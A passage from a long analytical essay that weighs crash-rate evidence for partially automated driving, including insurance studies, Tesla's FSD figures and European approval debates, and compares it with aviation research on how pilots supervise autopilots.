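More recent figures look much better for driver assistance, but they don't cover partial automation. In March 2026, HLDI announced a study of Mazdas that found up to 39% fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) gives the full results. It covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years and compares cars that have one of six bundles of features with cars that have none of the features.

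| Bundle | What it adds | Property damage claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Collision warning and emergency braking | −13% |
| B | Adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning, automatic high beams | −16% |
| C | Lane departure prevention | −19% |
| D | Emergency braking that also detects pedestrians | −30% |
| E | An alert for tired or inattentive drivers | −23% |
| F | Emergency braking in reverse | −39% |

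No bundle includes lane centering, so the study can't isolate its effect. Lane departure prevention differs from lane centering because it steers only when the car starts to drift out of its lane. The comparison closest to partial automation is between bundles A and B. Bundle B adds adaptive cruise control and two other features, and its reduction in claims was only three percentage points larger.

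The alert in bundle E is a basic form of driver monitoring that uses the car's forward camera and other vehicle data to look for signs of fatigue. Cars with the alert had no better claims results than cars without it. HLDI suggests this is because the alert works only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph. An alert active for so little driving would have to be extremely effective to change total claims, so the result is weak evidence about driver monitoring in general.

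Emergency braking in reverse works only at a few miles per hour, but cars with bundle F had about a fifth fewer property damage claims than cars with bundle E. If reverse braking caused that difference, it did so because a large share of claims come from drivers backing into things. A feature that works at parking speeds can therefore affect claims more than one that steers on a motorway, even if the steering feature prevents worse crashes.

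Confounding may affect the Mazda results as well. Cars with a heads-up display, which projects information onto the windshield, had 3% to 9% fewer claims for each of the five claim types HLDI examined. HLDI suggests this is because drivers spend less time looking down at the instruments. That could be right, but people who buy these cars may also drive differently, and HLDI had no equivalent of Cicchino's slow roads to test for this.

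### What a null result means

None of these studies gives good evidence that partial automation causes crashes, or that it prevents more crashes than crash avoidance features already do. The NTSB's concerns about BlueCruise rest on individual crashes, and the claims data neither confirm nor contradict them.

The studies also can't rule out large effects while the system is on. Suppose owners of the BMWs used Driving Assistant Plus for a fifth of their miles on limited-access roads, the highest average in the Volvo trial. Cicchino's confidence interval would then be compatible with the system either preventing every lane departure crash while it was on or nearly doubling them.

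The possible effect on the total number of crashes is much smaller. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving and it prevented every relevant crash, it would prevent about 3% of police-reported crashes. Emergency braking already prevents some of those. For a buyer who wants to avoid crashes of all kinds, emergency braking therefore matters more than automated steering, although this count gives minor and fatal crashes equal weight.

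Cicchino concludes that partial automation should be treated as a convenience feature until there is strong evidence that it improves safety. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to pay for it as a safety feature. A regulator deciding whether to restrict it has a harder problem, because a lack of evidence that it improves safety doesn't show that restricting it would save lives.

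These results are especially weak evidence about driver monitoring. The BMWs and Nissans were between five and eleven years old when IIHS published its findings in 2024. Both systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but neither used a camera to check where drivers were looking or a map to limit where the system could be used. The null result is therefore not a test of the safeguards that defenders of supervision now rely on.

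Super Cruise is hands-free but has both safeguards, driver monitoring and restriction to mapped roads. Cicchino cites a 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute that compared GM vehicles with and without the system. It found no meaningful difference in the risk of rear-end and lane departure crashes on limited-access highways. This suggests that letting drivers take their hands off the wheel did not cause a large increase in crashes, at least with these safeguards. But this study also compared cars by equipment rather than use, and many owners of Super Cruise hardly use it.

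A more informative study would compare the same drivers' crashes on the same roads with the system on and off. Insurers and police seldom know whether the system was on during a crash. Carmakers often do, because their cars record it, and some insurance is already priced using Tesla's own data.

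## Per-mile crash figures from manufacturers

Carmakers can have data that insurers and police lack on how far people drive with partial automation on and how many crashes happen while it is on. Tesla published a very large comparison based on such data to win European approval for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which it now sells in Europe under another name. This comparison is the strongest statistical case for supervised automation so far.

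### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard is named after an EU procedure for approving technology that conflicts with existing rules. It covers North America from January to October 2025 and compares cars using FSD on Tesla's newest hardware with Teslas driven manually. Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. A minor collision sets off neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds.

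On highways, cars with FSD on had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles, or 0.118 per million. Manually driven Teslas with crash avoidance features had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million. The incidence rate ratio is 0.55, which means 45% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD on. The table gives the rates for each type of road, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column compares the same North American FSD rates with those of manually driven Teslas in Europe.

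| Road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD on | Driven by hand | Ratio | Ratio to manual driving in Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.66) | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.21) |
| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.45) | 0.57 (0.39 to 0.84) |
| Busier town roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.51 (0.43 to 0.59) | 0.84 (0.72 to 1.00) |
| Minor local roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) | 0.96 (0.72 to 1.29) |

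Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD on, depending on the road, and minor ones were 48% to 59% less frequent. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Tesla's FSD figures cover miles driven with the system on, so they avoid the dilution that made the insurance studies so uninformative. Tesla's main baseline is manual driving with crash avoidance features, which is a stricter comparison than its other baseline, early Teslas without those features. The comparison with early Teslas gives larger reductions, of 71% to 90%.

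The trend over time also favours Tesla. On busier town roads, the major collision rate with FSD on fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. Better software would produce this pattern, which a fixed difference between cautious and careless owners can't explain. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold over the same period, so who used it and where may also have changed.

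### What Tesla does not control for

Tesla acknowledges that its figures don't account for weather, time of day, traffic density or driving difficulty, and that they are associations rather than estimates of FSD's effect. These limits matter because drivers choose when to switch the system on.

Suppose FSD made no difference to safety, and that on one type of road, driving in difficult conditions is five times as risky as driving in easy ones. If difficult conditions make up 25% of manual miles, the average risk is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. If they make up only 5% of FSD miles, because drivers take over in fog and roadworks, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. The difference in conditions alone would then produce a ratio of FSD risk to manual risk of 0.6, the same as Tesla reports for minor local roads.

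Road type is one such factor in Tesla's data. Highways are safer per mile than other roads, and they account for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles. FSD would appear to reduce major collisions by 61% if Tesla ignored road type, but adjusting for the four types of road lowers this to 49%. Adjusting for weather and traffic as well might lower it further, but nobody outside Tesla can say by how much.

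On highways, manually driven Teslas have 45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America. That gap is as large as the one Tesla reports for FSD, so differences in roads, traffic and drivers can produce such a gap without automation. Tesla claims in its summary that FSD in North America does better than European manual driving on every type of road, but its own highway ratio is 1.00, which means the rates are equal. That ratio doesn't show that FSD would bring no benefit in Europe, since it compares FSD on more dangerous roads with manual driving on safer ones.

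The cars and their owners also differ. All the FSD miles come from the newest hardware, while the manual miles include older Teslas. Tesla removes these differences in a separate study of lane changes, which includes only cars with the newest hardware whose owners opted in to FSD. There were 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD on, and 528 in 106 million made manually, a 99% lower rate with FSD. The reduction in minor collisions for highway driving generally is only 52%, which makes the 99% figure suspect. People may make the urgent or awkward lane changes themselves and leave the easy ones to the car.

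Teslas probably crash less often per mile with FSD on, but it is unclear how much of the difference FSD causes. Tesla could narrow this down by comparing crash rates with the system on and off for the same owners, on the same roads and at the same times, much as the Super Cruise researchers did for hard braking. ETSC spokesman Dudley Curtis has suggested that Tesla give its raw data to universities, according to *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新浪科技's summary of a Reuters investigation.

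### Crashes just after a takeover

Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, which is long enough to cover most emergencies. This guards against making the figures look better by switching the automation off just before impact, which carmakers are commonly suspected of doing.

Tesla's five-second window misses slower failures. If FSD disengages in heavy rain and the driver leaves the road ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. NHTSA uses a 30-second window for the crash reports it requires from carmakers. But the shorter window is unlikely to explain Tesla's result. At the manual rate, FSD's highway miles would have produced about 257 major collisions, and Tesla counted 142. To close the gap, the five-second window would have to have missed about 115 more, nearly as many as Tesla counted.

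### The car and its supervisor

Every figure in the table measures a car and a driver working together. A low crash rate could come from a car that seldom fails or from drivers who catch nearly every failure, and Tesla's figures can't separate the two. Tesla accepts this and argues that regulators shouldn't judge FSD by its manoeuvres alone, because driver monitoring and takeovers are part of the design.

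Tesla's tests in six European cities suggest that FSD still needs a supervising driver in cities. Trained drivers repeatedly took FSD round routes of roughly 30 to 55 km, and a test at a junction, crossing or sign counted as failed if the driver had to step in to keep the car safe or legal. FSD passed about 99% of more than 230,000 tests, but it failed more than 2,200 over about 23,000 km, or about one every 10 km. It failed 7% of the tests at stop signs and 2.5% of those at traffic lights. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. Drivers stepped in less often than the failure count suggests, because one intervention can fail several tests at once, and Tesla chose the routes to be hard.

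Tesla offers evidence that supervisors stay alert. In a sample of about 3.6 million highway miles, its monitoring detected fatigue 0.44 times per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 1.34 times in manual driving. This is surprising because train drivers supervising automation reported more fatigue than drivers of less automated trains. FSD may be less tiring than manual driving. But Tesla says its drowsiness alert responds to "fatigued driving patterns", and if these include weaving in the lane, the alert could miss fatigue while the car steers itself. Popa also reported videos of 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the monitoring doesn't reliably catch sleep.

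The other evidence is that drivers received a monitoring warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, and that only 0.6% followed a request to look at the road. Tesla concludes that drivers were highly attentive. But a lack of warnings shows attention only if the system warns every inattentive driver, which Ford's failed to do in San Antonio. The 2.5% figure is also not especially low, since it would mean about one warning every five minutes if warnings are as common at other times.

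### Manoeuvres whatever the driver is doing

Tesla asked for five exemptions from UN Regulation 171. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself, on highways and on other roads, without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can watch the driver. Another would allow higher cornering forces, and another would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to suit surrounding traffic.

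Tesla's remaining request is that the car be free to start a manoeuvre whatever state it detects the driver to be in, even while it is warning the driver to pay attention. The practical case for this is that a car in a city has to turn and change lanes constantly. If it held off whenever the driver glanced away, it might miss its exit or stop in an awkward place, and staying put isn't always safer.

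But the request weakens the argument for the other exemptions. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's main way of managing risk. Under this exemption, the car could change lanes when it has detected that the driver isn't supervising it. A rule could distinguish manoeuvres that can wait, such as overtaking, from those that can't, such as leaving a lane that is about to end.

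Tesla supports the request mainly by showing that the situation is rare. But 2.5% of 513 million is still about 13 million lane changes in two months, including three million that followed a request to look at the road. Judging the risk requires knowing how often those lane changes go wrong. Tesla recorded 42 minor collisions during FSD lane changes and could report how many followed a warning. If lane changes after a warning were no riskier than others, about one of the 42 collisions would have followed a warning on average, so even this test could detect only a large increase in risk.

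### How many miles without a death?

Tesla's largest claims are about saving lives, but deaths are so rare per mile that measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving. If deaths occur at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

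People die on US roads at a rate of about 1.10 per 100 million miles. To show that a system is no worse than this, a carmaker would need

n = 3 / (1.10 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

without a single death. A fairer baseline would be stricter, because the US average includes old cars, motorcycles and drunk drivers. If a sober person in a new car has half the average risk, the requirement doubles to about 545 million miles. Showing an improvement is harder still. At the average US rate, the 350 or so deaths needed in a comparison group to detect a 20% reduction would take about 32 billion miles.

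Tesla owners have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD on, which is enough for Tesla to estimate a death rate in North America. Tesla instead compares rates of airbag deployment. Airbag deployments are a reasonable guide to serious crashes, but they can miss pedestrian deaths, because hitting a pedestrian may not set off an airbag.

Tesla's mileage in Europe is far too small to show whether FSD reduces collisions. Its trained drivers covered about a million miles there with FSD on and had no collisions. At the rates for ordinary European owners driving manually, the same distance would produce about one collision on average, major or minor, with roughly a one in three chance of none.

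Tesla used indirect signs of danger in its European comparison, including emergency braking, hard cornering, horn use and how often the car signals. Seven traffic safety researchers who examined the work for Reuters found serious faults in it, Claims Journal reported. They considered honking and signalling poor indicators of crash risk, and objected that Tesla compared its own professional drivers with ordinary owners. All seven said the study gives no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

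Some of these measures would favour FSD regardless of how safe it was. The car never sounds its horn by itself, so a supervising driver probably honks less. Emergency braking is a better measure, but FSD and the emergency brakes may misjudge a scene in the same way, in which case neither reacts. Even on this measure, FSD did slightly worse than manual driving on minor local roads in Europe, though the comparison is very imprecise because it is based on only 37 activations.

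Tesla has also used weaker figures than those in its dashboard. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of what Tesla showed Swedish and Dutch officials. According to 新浪科技, one presentation claimed that Teslas using FSD go more than seven times as far between collisions as the average American driver, and that the system could save 32,000 lives. For the first claim, Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own cars with crashes of all kinds in other, mostly older vehicles. For the second, it assumed that Teslas using FSD would replace every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles.

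### What an insurance discount shows

The US insurer Lemonade charges Tesla owners about 50% less for each mile they drive with FSD on. Unlike Tesla, Lemonade loses money if those miles are more dangerous than it expects, so the discount is a sign that it finds Tesla's figures believable.

But an insurer needs to predict claims, whatever their cause. If people switch FSD on mainly for easy driving, those miles should cost less to insure even if the system prevents no crashes. Tesla's data give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If FSD miles had the same major collision rates as manual ones on each type of road, their overall rate would still be about 22% lower, because more of them are on highways. This difference alone could justify nearly half of Lemonade's discount for an insurer that charged the same price on every road.

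Lemonade may also price its new product at a loss for a while to attract Tesla owners, who might insure their homes with it too. Its claims record after several years would be better evidence than its opening price, especially if it published claims per mile with the system on and off for the same customers.

### Other carmakers and US crash reports

GM has said that its customers have driven hundreds of millions of miles with Super Cruise without a reported crash attributed to the system. This is a weaker claim than saying that no crashes happened while the system was on, because such crashes could be attributed to something else, such as the driver. A carmaker that reasoned, as Ford did after the NTSB's investigation, that its system had no defects could leave both fatal BlueCruise crashes out of such a count. Totals like these also lack a comparison group, which Tesla's dashboard at least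 provides.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes above a certain severity if a Level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before. These reports can't be used to check carmakers' per-mile claims, because they don't include how far people drove with each system. Tesla has filed 2,439 of them, about 85% of the total, but that is not a reliable measure of its share of crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, so the company learns of crashes that other companies may never hear about. Tesla owners may also use automation more.

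Companies can also withhold details as confidential. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in the United States involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. Supervised automation might introduce new mistakes of this kind, but without the details, other researchers can't tell whether it did so here.

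### The Dutch approval

The Dutch authority RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of examination. Its decision relied heavily on driver monitoring. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel, and a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings temporarily loses access to the system. RDW first said that because of "continuous strict monitoring", FSD "is safer than other driver assistance systems". After a parliamentary discussion in June, it said FSD was "at least as safe as" those systems.

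The weaker wording is closer to the legal test, which Traficom says requires an applicant under this procedure to show a level of safety at least equivalent to that of the current requirements. An approval can therefore be lawful without any evidence that FSD is safer than driving the same car manually. RDW goes further by claiming that correct use of the system makes a positive contribution to road safety, but it has not published data that would establish this.

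RDW audited how Tesla collected its data, carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and now requires monthly safety reports instead of annual ones. However, Claims Journal reported that Tesla repeatedly pressed the agency to scale back its examination and had some success in setting the terms of the tests. RDW maintains that contact with a manufacturer is routine and doesn't compromise its independence. Outsiders can't easily judge this because, according to Popa, the safety file is sealed at Tesla's request.

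By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. At the average European rate for manually driven Teslas, they would have had about four airbag crashes over that distance. Zero airbag crashes would be mildly encouraging, but RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. If there were no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 20 deaths per 100 million miles, which is far too high to be reassuring.

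### The objections and the EU vote

ETSC has asked the other EU countries not to follow the Dutch. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond the crash avoidance features that EU law already requires, and that nobody has shown that overreliance stays under control through months of ordinary use. It adds that Europe has no independent body like the NTSB to investigate if something goes wrong. NHTSA is investigating the US version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras can't see properly.

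The point about months of use is the strongest, because neither Tesla's trained drivers nor RDW's test runs can reveal the habits that owners develop. The point about missing benefits is weaker than it sounds, since ETSC bases it on the IIHS research, which could easily have missed a real effect.

In response to comparisons with the United States, RDW has said that the US and European versions of the software are not comparable. This weakens ETSC's use of the US investigations, but it weakens Tesla's case at least as much, because all of Tesla's useful crash data come from North America. Its figures on warnings before lane changes also come from the North American monitoring system.

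Other regulators have more specific worries. Traficom views the system positively overall and thinks it often makes safer decisions than a person. But it notes that a hands-off driver has to find the wheel before steering, possibly while the wheel is turning. It also found that drivers can set FSD to go up to 50% over the detected speed limit, except on motorways. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) calls on governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. Tesla reports that in 98% of the samples it analysed, the car went no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it, but that traffic may itself have been speeding.

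EU countries could vote on Tesla's assisted driving technology on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Nearly a dozen countries have already followed the Netherlands, and France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must first make safety changes.

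The vote will also affect other carmakers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) points out that if the closed committee approves Tesla's system, the Commission would have to start changing the general rules to match. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any carmaker could sell similar technology. They could do so under rules that Europe had changed based on Tesla's data, even if their own cars and driver monitoring were worse.

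## What airline flying shows about supervising automation

Defenders of supervised driving often cite airliners, which fly mostly on autopilot and rarely crash. Critics cite them too, because investigators keep finding crews that failed to notice what their aircraft was doing. On an average flight, a pilot flies by hand for two to seven minutes, according to Pritchett, a researcher quoted by the US transport department's Volpe Center. The rest of the time, pilots mainly manage the automation, watch outside and talk to controllers.

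The airline safety record shows that people and automation can achieve very low crash rates together. But airlines also rely on many other safeguards, so the record isn't evidence that pilots monitor automation well. Researchers have therefore tested pilots' monitoring directly.

### How often pilots miss things

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so occupied with a failed indicator light that they didn't notice the plane descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by having one pilot fly while the other, called the pilot monitoring, watches for problems and calls out set altitudes as the plane nears them.

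*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) tested how well 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, monitored descents in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot monitored three descents of about 16 minutes and had nine altitudes to call out in total. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made all nine.

The pilots' performance did not fall over time, perhaps because other tasks kept interrupting their monitoring. But those tasks also caused them to miss callouts. They made 82% of callouts when only monitoring, and 42% when also talking or operating equipment.

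About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it had nothing to do with the flight. On arrivals, where the altitudes to call out came one right after another, pilots who then reported unrelated thoughts had made 68% of their callouts, compared with 91% for those thinking about the flight. Closer to the airport, where there were gaps between altitudes, the pattern reversed. Pilots there daydreamed mostly during the gaps, and it seemed to do no harm. Drivers can't time their daydreams this way because they don't know when a stopped car will appear.

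A missed callout is much less serious than a missed hazard, since another pilot is flying the plane. The other pilot in this experiment worked for the researchers and volunteered no help, so real crews may catch more. But the pilots knew someone was watching them, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

Pilots' minds also seem to wander less when they are responsible for flying the plane. When the automation was doing most of the flying, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time as the pilot monitoring, but 21% as the pilot flying, although both jobs were mostly watching. A Level 2 driver is responsible for the car, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often a driver's mind would wander.

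An earlier experiment gives defenders of automation some support. In *Thoughts in flight* (2014), Casner and Schooler had 18 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York and choose between two levels of automation. With more automation, pilots spent more of their time thinking ahead about the flight (56% compared with 29%) but no more on unrelated thoughts (18% compared with 21%). Unrelated thoughts depended more on how well the flight was going, taking up 21% of the time when the plane was on course to meet its targets and 7% when it wasn't. Casner and Schooler warn that fixing the remaining bugs in cockpit automation might therefore lead to more mind-wandering, which is the paradox critics describe.

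### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose the skills they need for a takeover. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that whether they do depends on the skill. They had 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two said they at least sometimes practised without any of the usual aids.

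The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also blocked the simulator's air pressure sensors, which made every airspeed reading wrong, and disabled the alert that would have told the pilots about the fault. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. In a stall, the wings no longer produce enough lift. Half set off the warning at least four times. Pilots whose minds had wandered more during the session had more trouble, though this correlation comes from only 16 people.

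If the same holds for cars, drivers who use automation a lot will still be able to steer and brake but may get worse at anticipating what other traffic will do.

### Mode errors in the cockpit

Like drivers, pilots can be mistaken about what their automation is doing. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) credit much of the early research on this to Sarter and Woods, who studied the computer that guides an airliner along a programmed route. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had run into trouble were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower.

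In 25 reports of specific incidents, pilots said they couldn't picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what the plane did. In nine, the plane surprised them by not starting its descent at the planned point. The system could also change modes without a command from the pilot, for example when the plane reached a target altitude.

Sarter and Woods found that pilots had the most trouble moving between levels of automation, rather than going from automatic to fully manual flight. Drivers face similar changes when a hands-free car switches to hands-on steering and then to cruise control alone.

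A clearer display helps only if pilots look at it and understand it. *Automation Monitoring* (2000) describes a study that tracked the eyes of 20 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight, to find out whether monitoring fails because pilots look in the wrong places or because they don't know what to expect. The results, which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007, pointed to both causes. Pilots often failed to notice mode changes, and some looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the flight. A system that checked only where pilots were looking would have missed this lack of understanding.

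### Air France 447: four minutes and a prompt

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. French investigators reconstructed the next four minutes from the flight recorders.

The autopilot switched itself off with an alert, and the automatic thrust control soon switched off too. The flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, but by then the stall warning was sounding. The warning continued for 54 seconds, and the pilot kept the nose up.

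The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off. Soon the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the computers accepted the speed again and the warning restarted. The plane hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

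The crew knew they had lost their airspeed readings but apparently never recognised the stall. At one point, the pilot flying thought the plane was going too fast. Keeping the nose and engine power roughly where they had been at the start would probably have been enough.

The pilots were prompted to take over and had far more time than any driver gets. They were awake and trying hard to understand their instruments, so a camera checking their attention would have detected no problem. The accident therefore supports Bainbridge's argument about skills and understanding more than it supports the vigilance research.

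### Asiana 214: a throttle that had stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, a captain who was still training on the Boeing 777 was flying an Asiana Airlines 777 towards San Francisco to land in good weather. According to the NTSB's investigation, the plane was too high, so he selected a mode he expected to bring it down. But the crew had already set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the plane began to climb towards it. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the plane's speed, although he believed it still would.

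That was about 80 seconds before impact. At 500 feet, with about 34 seconds left, the speed was close to the target of 137 knots, but the engines were idling and the plane was descending too fast. The crew should have abandoned the landing then. At 200 feet, with about 16 seconds left, the speed was down to about 120 knots. The crew now realised they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The plane hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

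The flight had four pilots, three of whom were in the cockpit. Casner and Schooler point out that a simple instrument in plain view showed the falling speed. Extra people evidently don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, particularly if they all believe the automation is handling it.

The throttle worked as Boeing had designed it, just as Ford's cruise control worked as designed when it did not respond to the stationary cars. In both cases, the automation had stopped protecting people from a particular danger, and the person in charge had to know that. Drivers are less likely than pilots to know this, and they have less time to find out.

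### Cockpits and cars compared

| | Airline cockpit | Level 2 car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection and training | Pilots qualify on each aircraft type and return for training at least once a year | Anyone with a driving licence, usually without training on the system |
| Second person | A pilot whose job is to monitor | At most a passenger with no assigned duties |
| Procedures | Checklists, callouts and rules for abandoning a landing | An owner's manual that drivers seldom consult |
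| Outside help | Air traffic controllers | Nobody watches for conflicts between cars |
| Separation | Typically five nautical miles or 1,000 feet of altitude in cruise | Often less than 60 metres |
| Time to respond | Often minutes in cruise, but much less near the ground | Often a few seconds |

Casner, Hutchins and Norman argued in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016) that cars will have all of aviation's problems with automation and more, because aviation has more redundancy and pilots at altitude have more time to respond. The safety researcher Meshkati makes a similar point in USC Viterbi's *When Robots Take the Wheel* (2018), noting that a pilot may have thousands of feet of altitude to try several times to recover, while a driver in dense traffic may have a split second and one attempt.

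The Asiana pilots had more time to react than the driver in San Antonio. Even the last 34 seconds of their flight were almost three times as long as the 12 seconds for which the stopped Honda should have been visible. Airliners also carry a system that warns pilots to climb or descend if another plane gets too close, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two would be nearest each other. A driver may have only about four seconds to start braking for a stopped truck.

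Drivers usually face simpler emergencies than pilots do. The Air France crew had to diagnose a confusing fault before they could respond well. A driver who sees a stopped truck usually needs only to brake or steer, and a car can often reach safety by stopping. More time would therefore probably help drivers more than it helped that crew.

A second pilot can greatly reduce the number of missed problems. If two pilots each independently missed a quarter of problems, both would miss only one in 16. The real benefit is smaller because pilots in the same cockpit see the same displays and may make the same assumptions, as the Asiana crash illustrates.

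It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety comes from training. Casner and Hutchins point out that the US airline crash rate stayed level between 1983 and 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. The rate fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were teaching crews how automation works and how it affects their attention. That timing is consistent with a benefit from training, but other things were changing too. In 2000, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to install better terrain warnings. Casner and colleagues' results also call for caution, because pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots when the simulator's instruments failed.

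Since 2019, FAA rules have required the pilot who isn't flying to carry out assigned monitoring duties, and have required simulator training in stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management advises airlines to train pilots in monitoring and to give them opportunities to fly manually. The FAA had earlier suggested flying manually when the workload is low. No comparable rules require the owner of a Level 2 car to learn how it fails or to practise taking over.

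### What a car could copy

Carmakers could copy some cockpit procedures cheaply. Pilots call out important changes so that both know about them, and a car could announce aloud that it has stopped steering. Casner and Hutchins suggest that it could also point out developing threats, such as a cyclist who is hard to see at night, as a good co-pilot would. But too many announcements would annoy drivers, and the callout experiment suggests that talking can itself cause people to miss things.

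Rules for abandoning a landing are also worth copying, because they let pilots decide in advance when to stop trying. A car could, for example, end hands-free driving at roadworks without asking the driver to judge whether it was still safe. The Asiana crew didn't follow their rule, but software can enforce one if the car can detect the condition that triggers it.

A car can also give its driver more time by keeping further back. At 70 mph, increasing the gap to the vehicle in front from two seconds to four adds about 63 metres. If that vehicle swerves around an obstacle, as in the Volvo experiments, the driver behind has about two more seconds to respond. Other drivers would often move into the gap, so this would work best in light traffic. Driving more slowly helps too, but no car can provide the separation that planes have in cruise.

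Training is harder to copy. Casner and Hutchins propose a minimum that every driver should know, including that people overestimate their ability to take over and that drowsiness is a bigger problem when the automation is driving. Carmakers could teach this in a short lesson, but requiring millions of owners to attend yearly simulator sessions isn't realistic. A car also can't supply a second trained person or a controller.

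Gaze monitoring does only part of what a second pilot does. The pilot monitoring watches the plane's path and can speak up when it is wrong. A driver-facing camera can detect that the driver has fallen asleep or is looking down, as a second pilot would, but it can't tell whether the car is about to hit something.

Emergency braking is closer to a second pilot because it monitors the road and can brake without the driver. It works best as a second check if it can detect hazards that the automation misses. In Philadelphia, emergency braking didn't help because the Ford's sensors detected the stopped car too late.

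People may also come to depend on a backup. Casner and Hutchins describe a 1988 crash in which a crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. A warning system should have caught the mistake, but it wasn't working, and 14 people died. Drivers could similarly start to rely on attention alerts to know when to look up. Unlike the flap warning, attention alerts don't detect whether there is any danger.

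## Why developers chose Level 2, Level 3 or Level 4

Developers seldom publish their tests of people supervising automated cars, but the products they choose to build are indirect evidence of what they saw in those tests. Those choices also depend on what will sell and who pays after a crash. According to S&P Global, the driver remains responsible at Level 2, while the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. A company's choice is therefore better evidence about drivers when the company also describes its tests.

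### Google's trial with its own employees

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the best-known of these tests. In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the freeway part of their commute. The employees merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them to pay attention all the time, and they signed forms promising to do so. They knew a camera was filming them.

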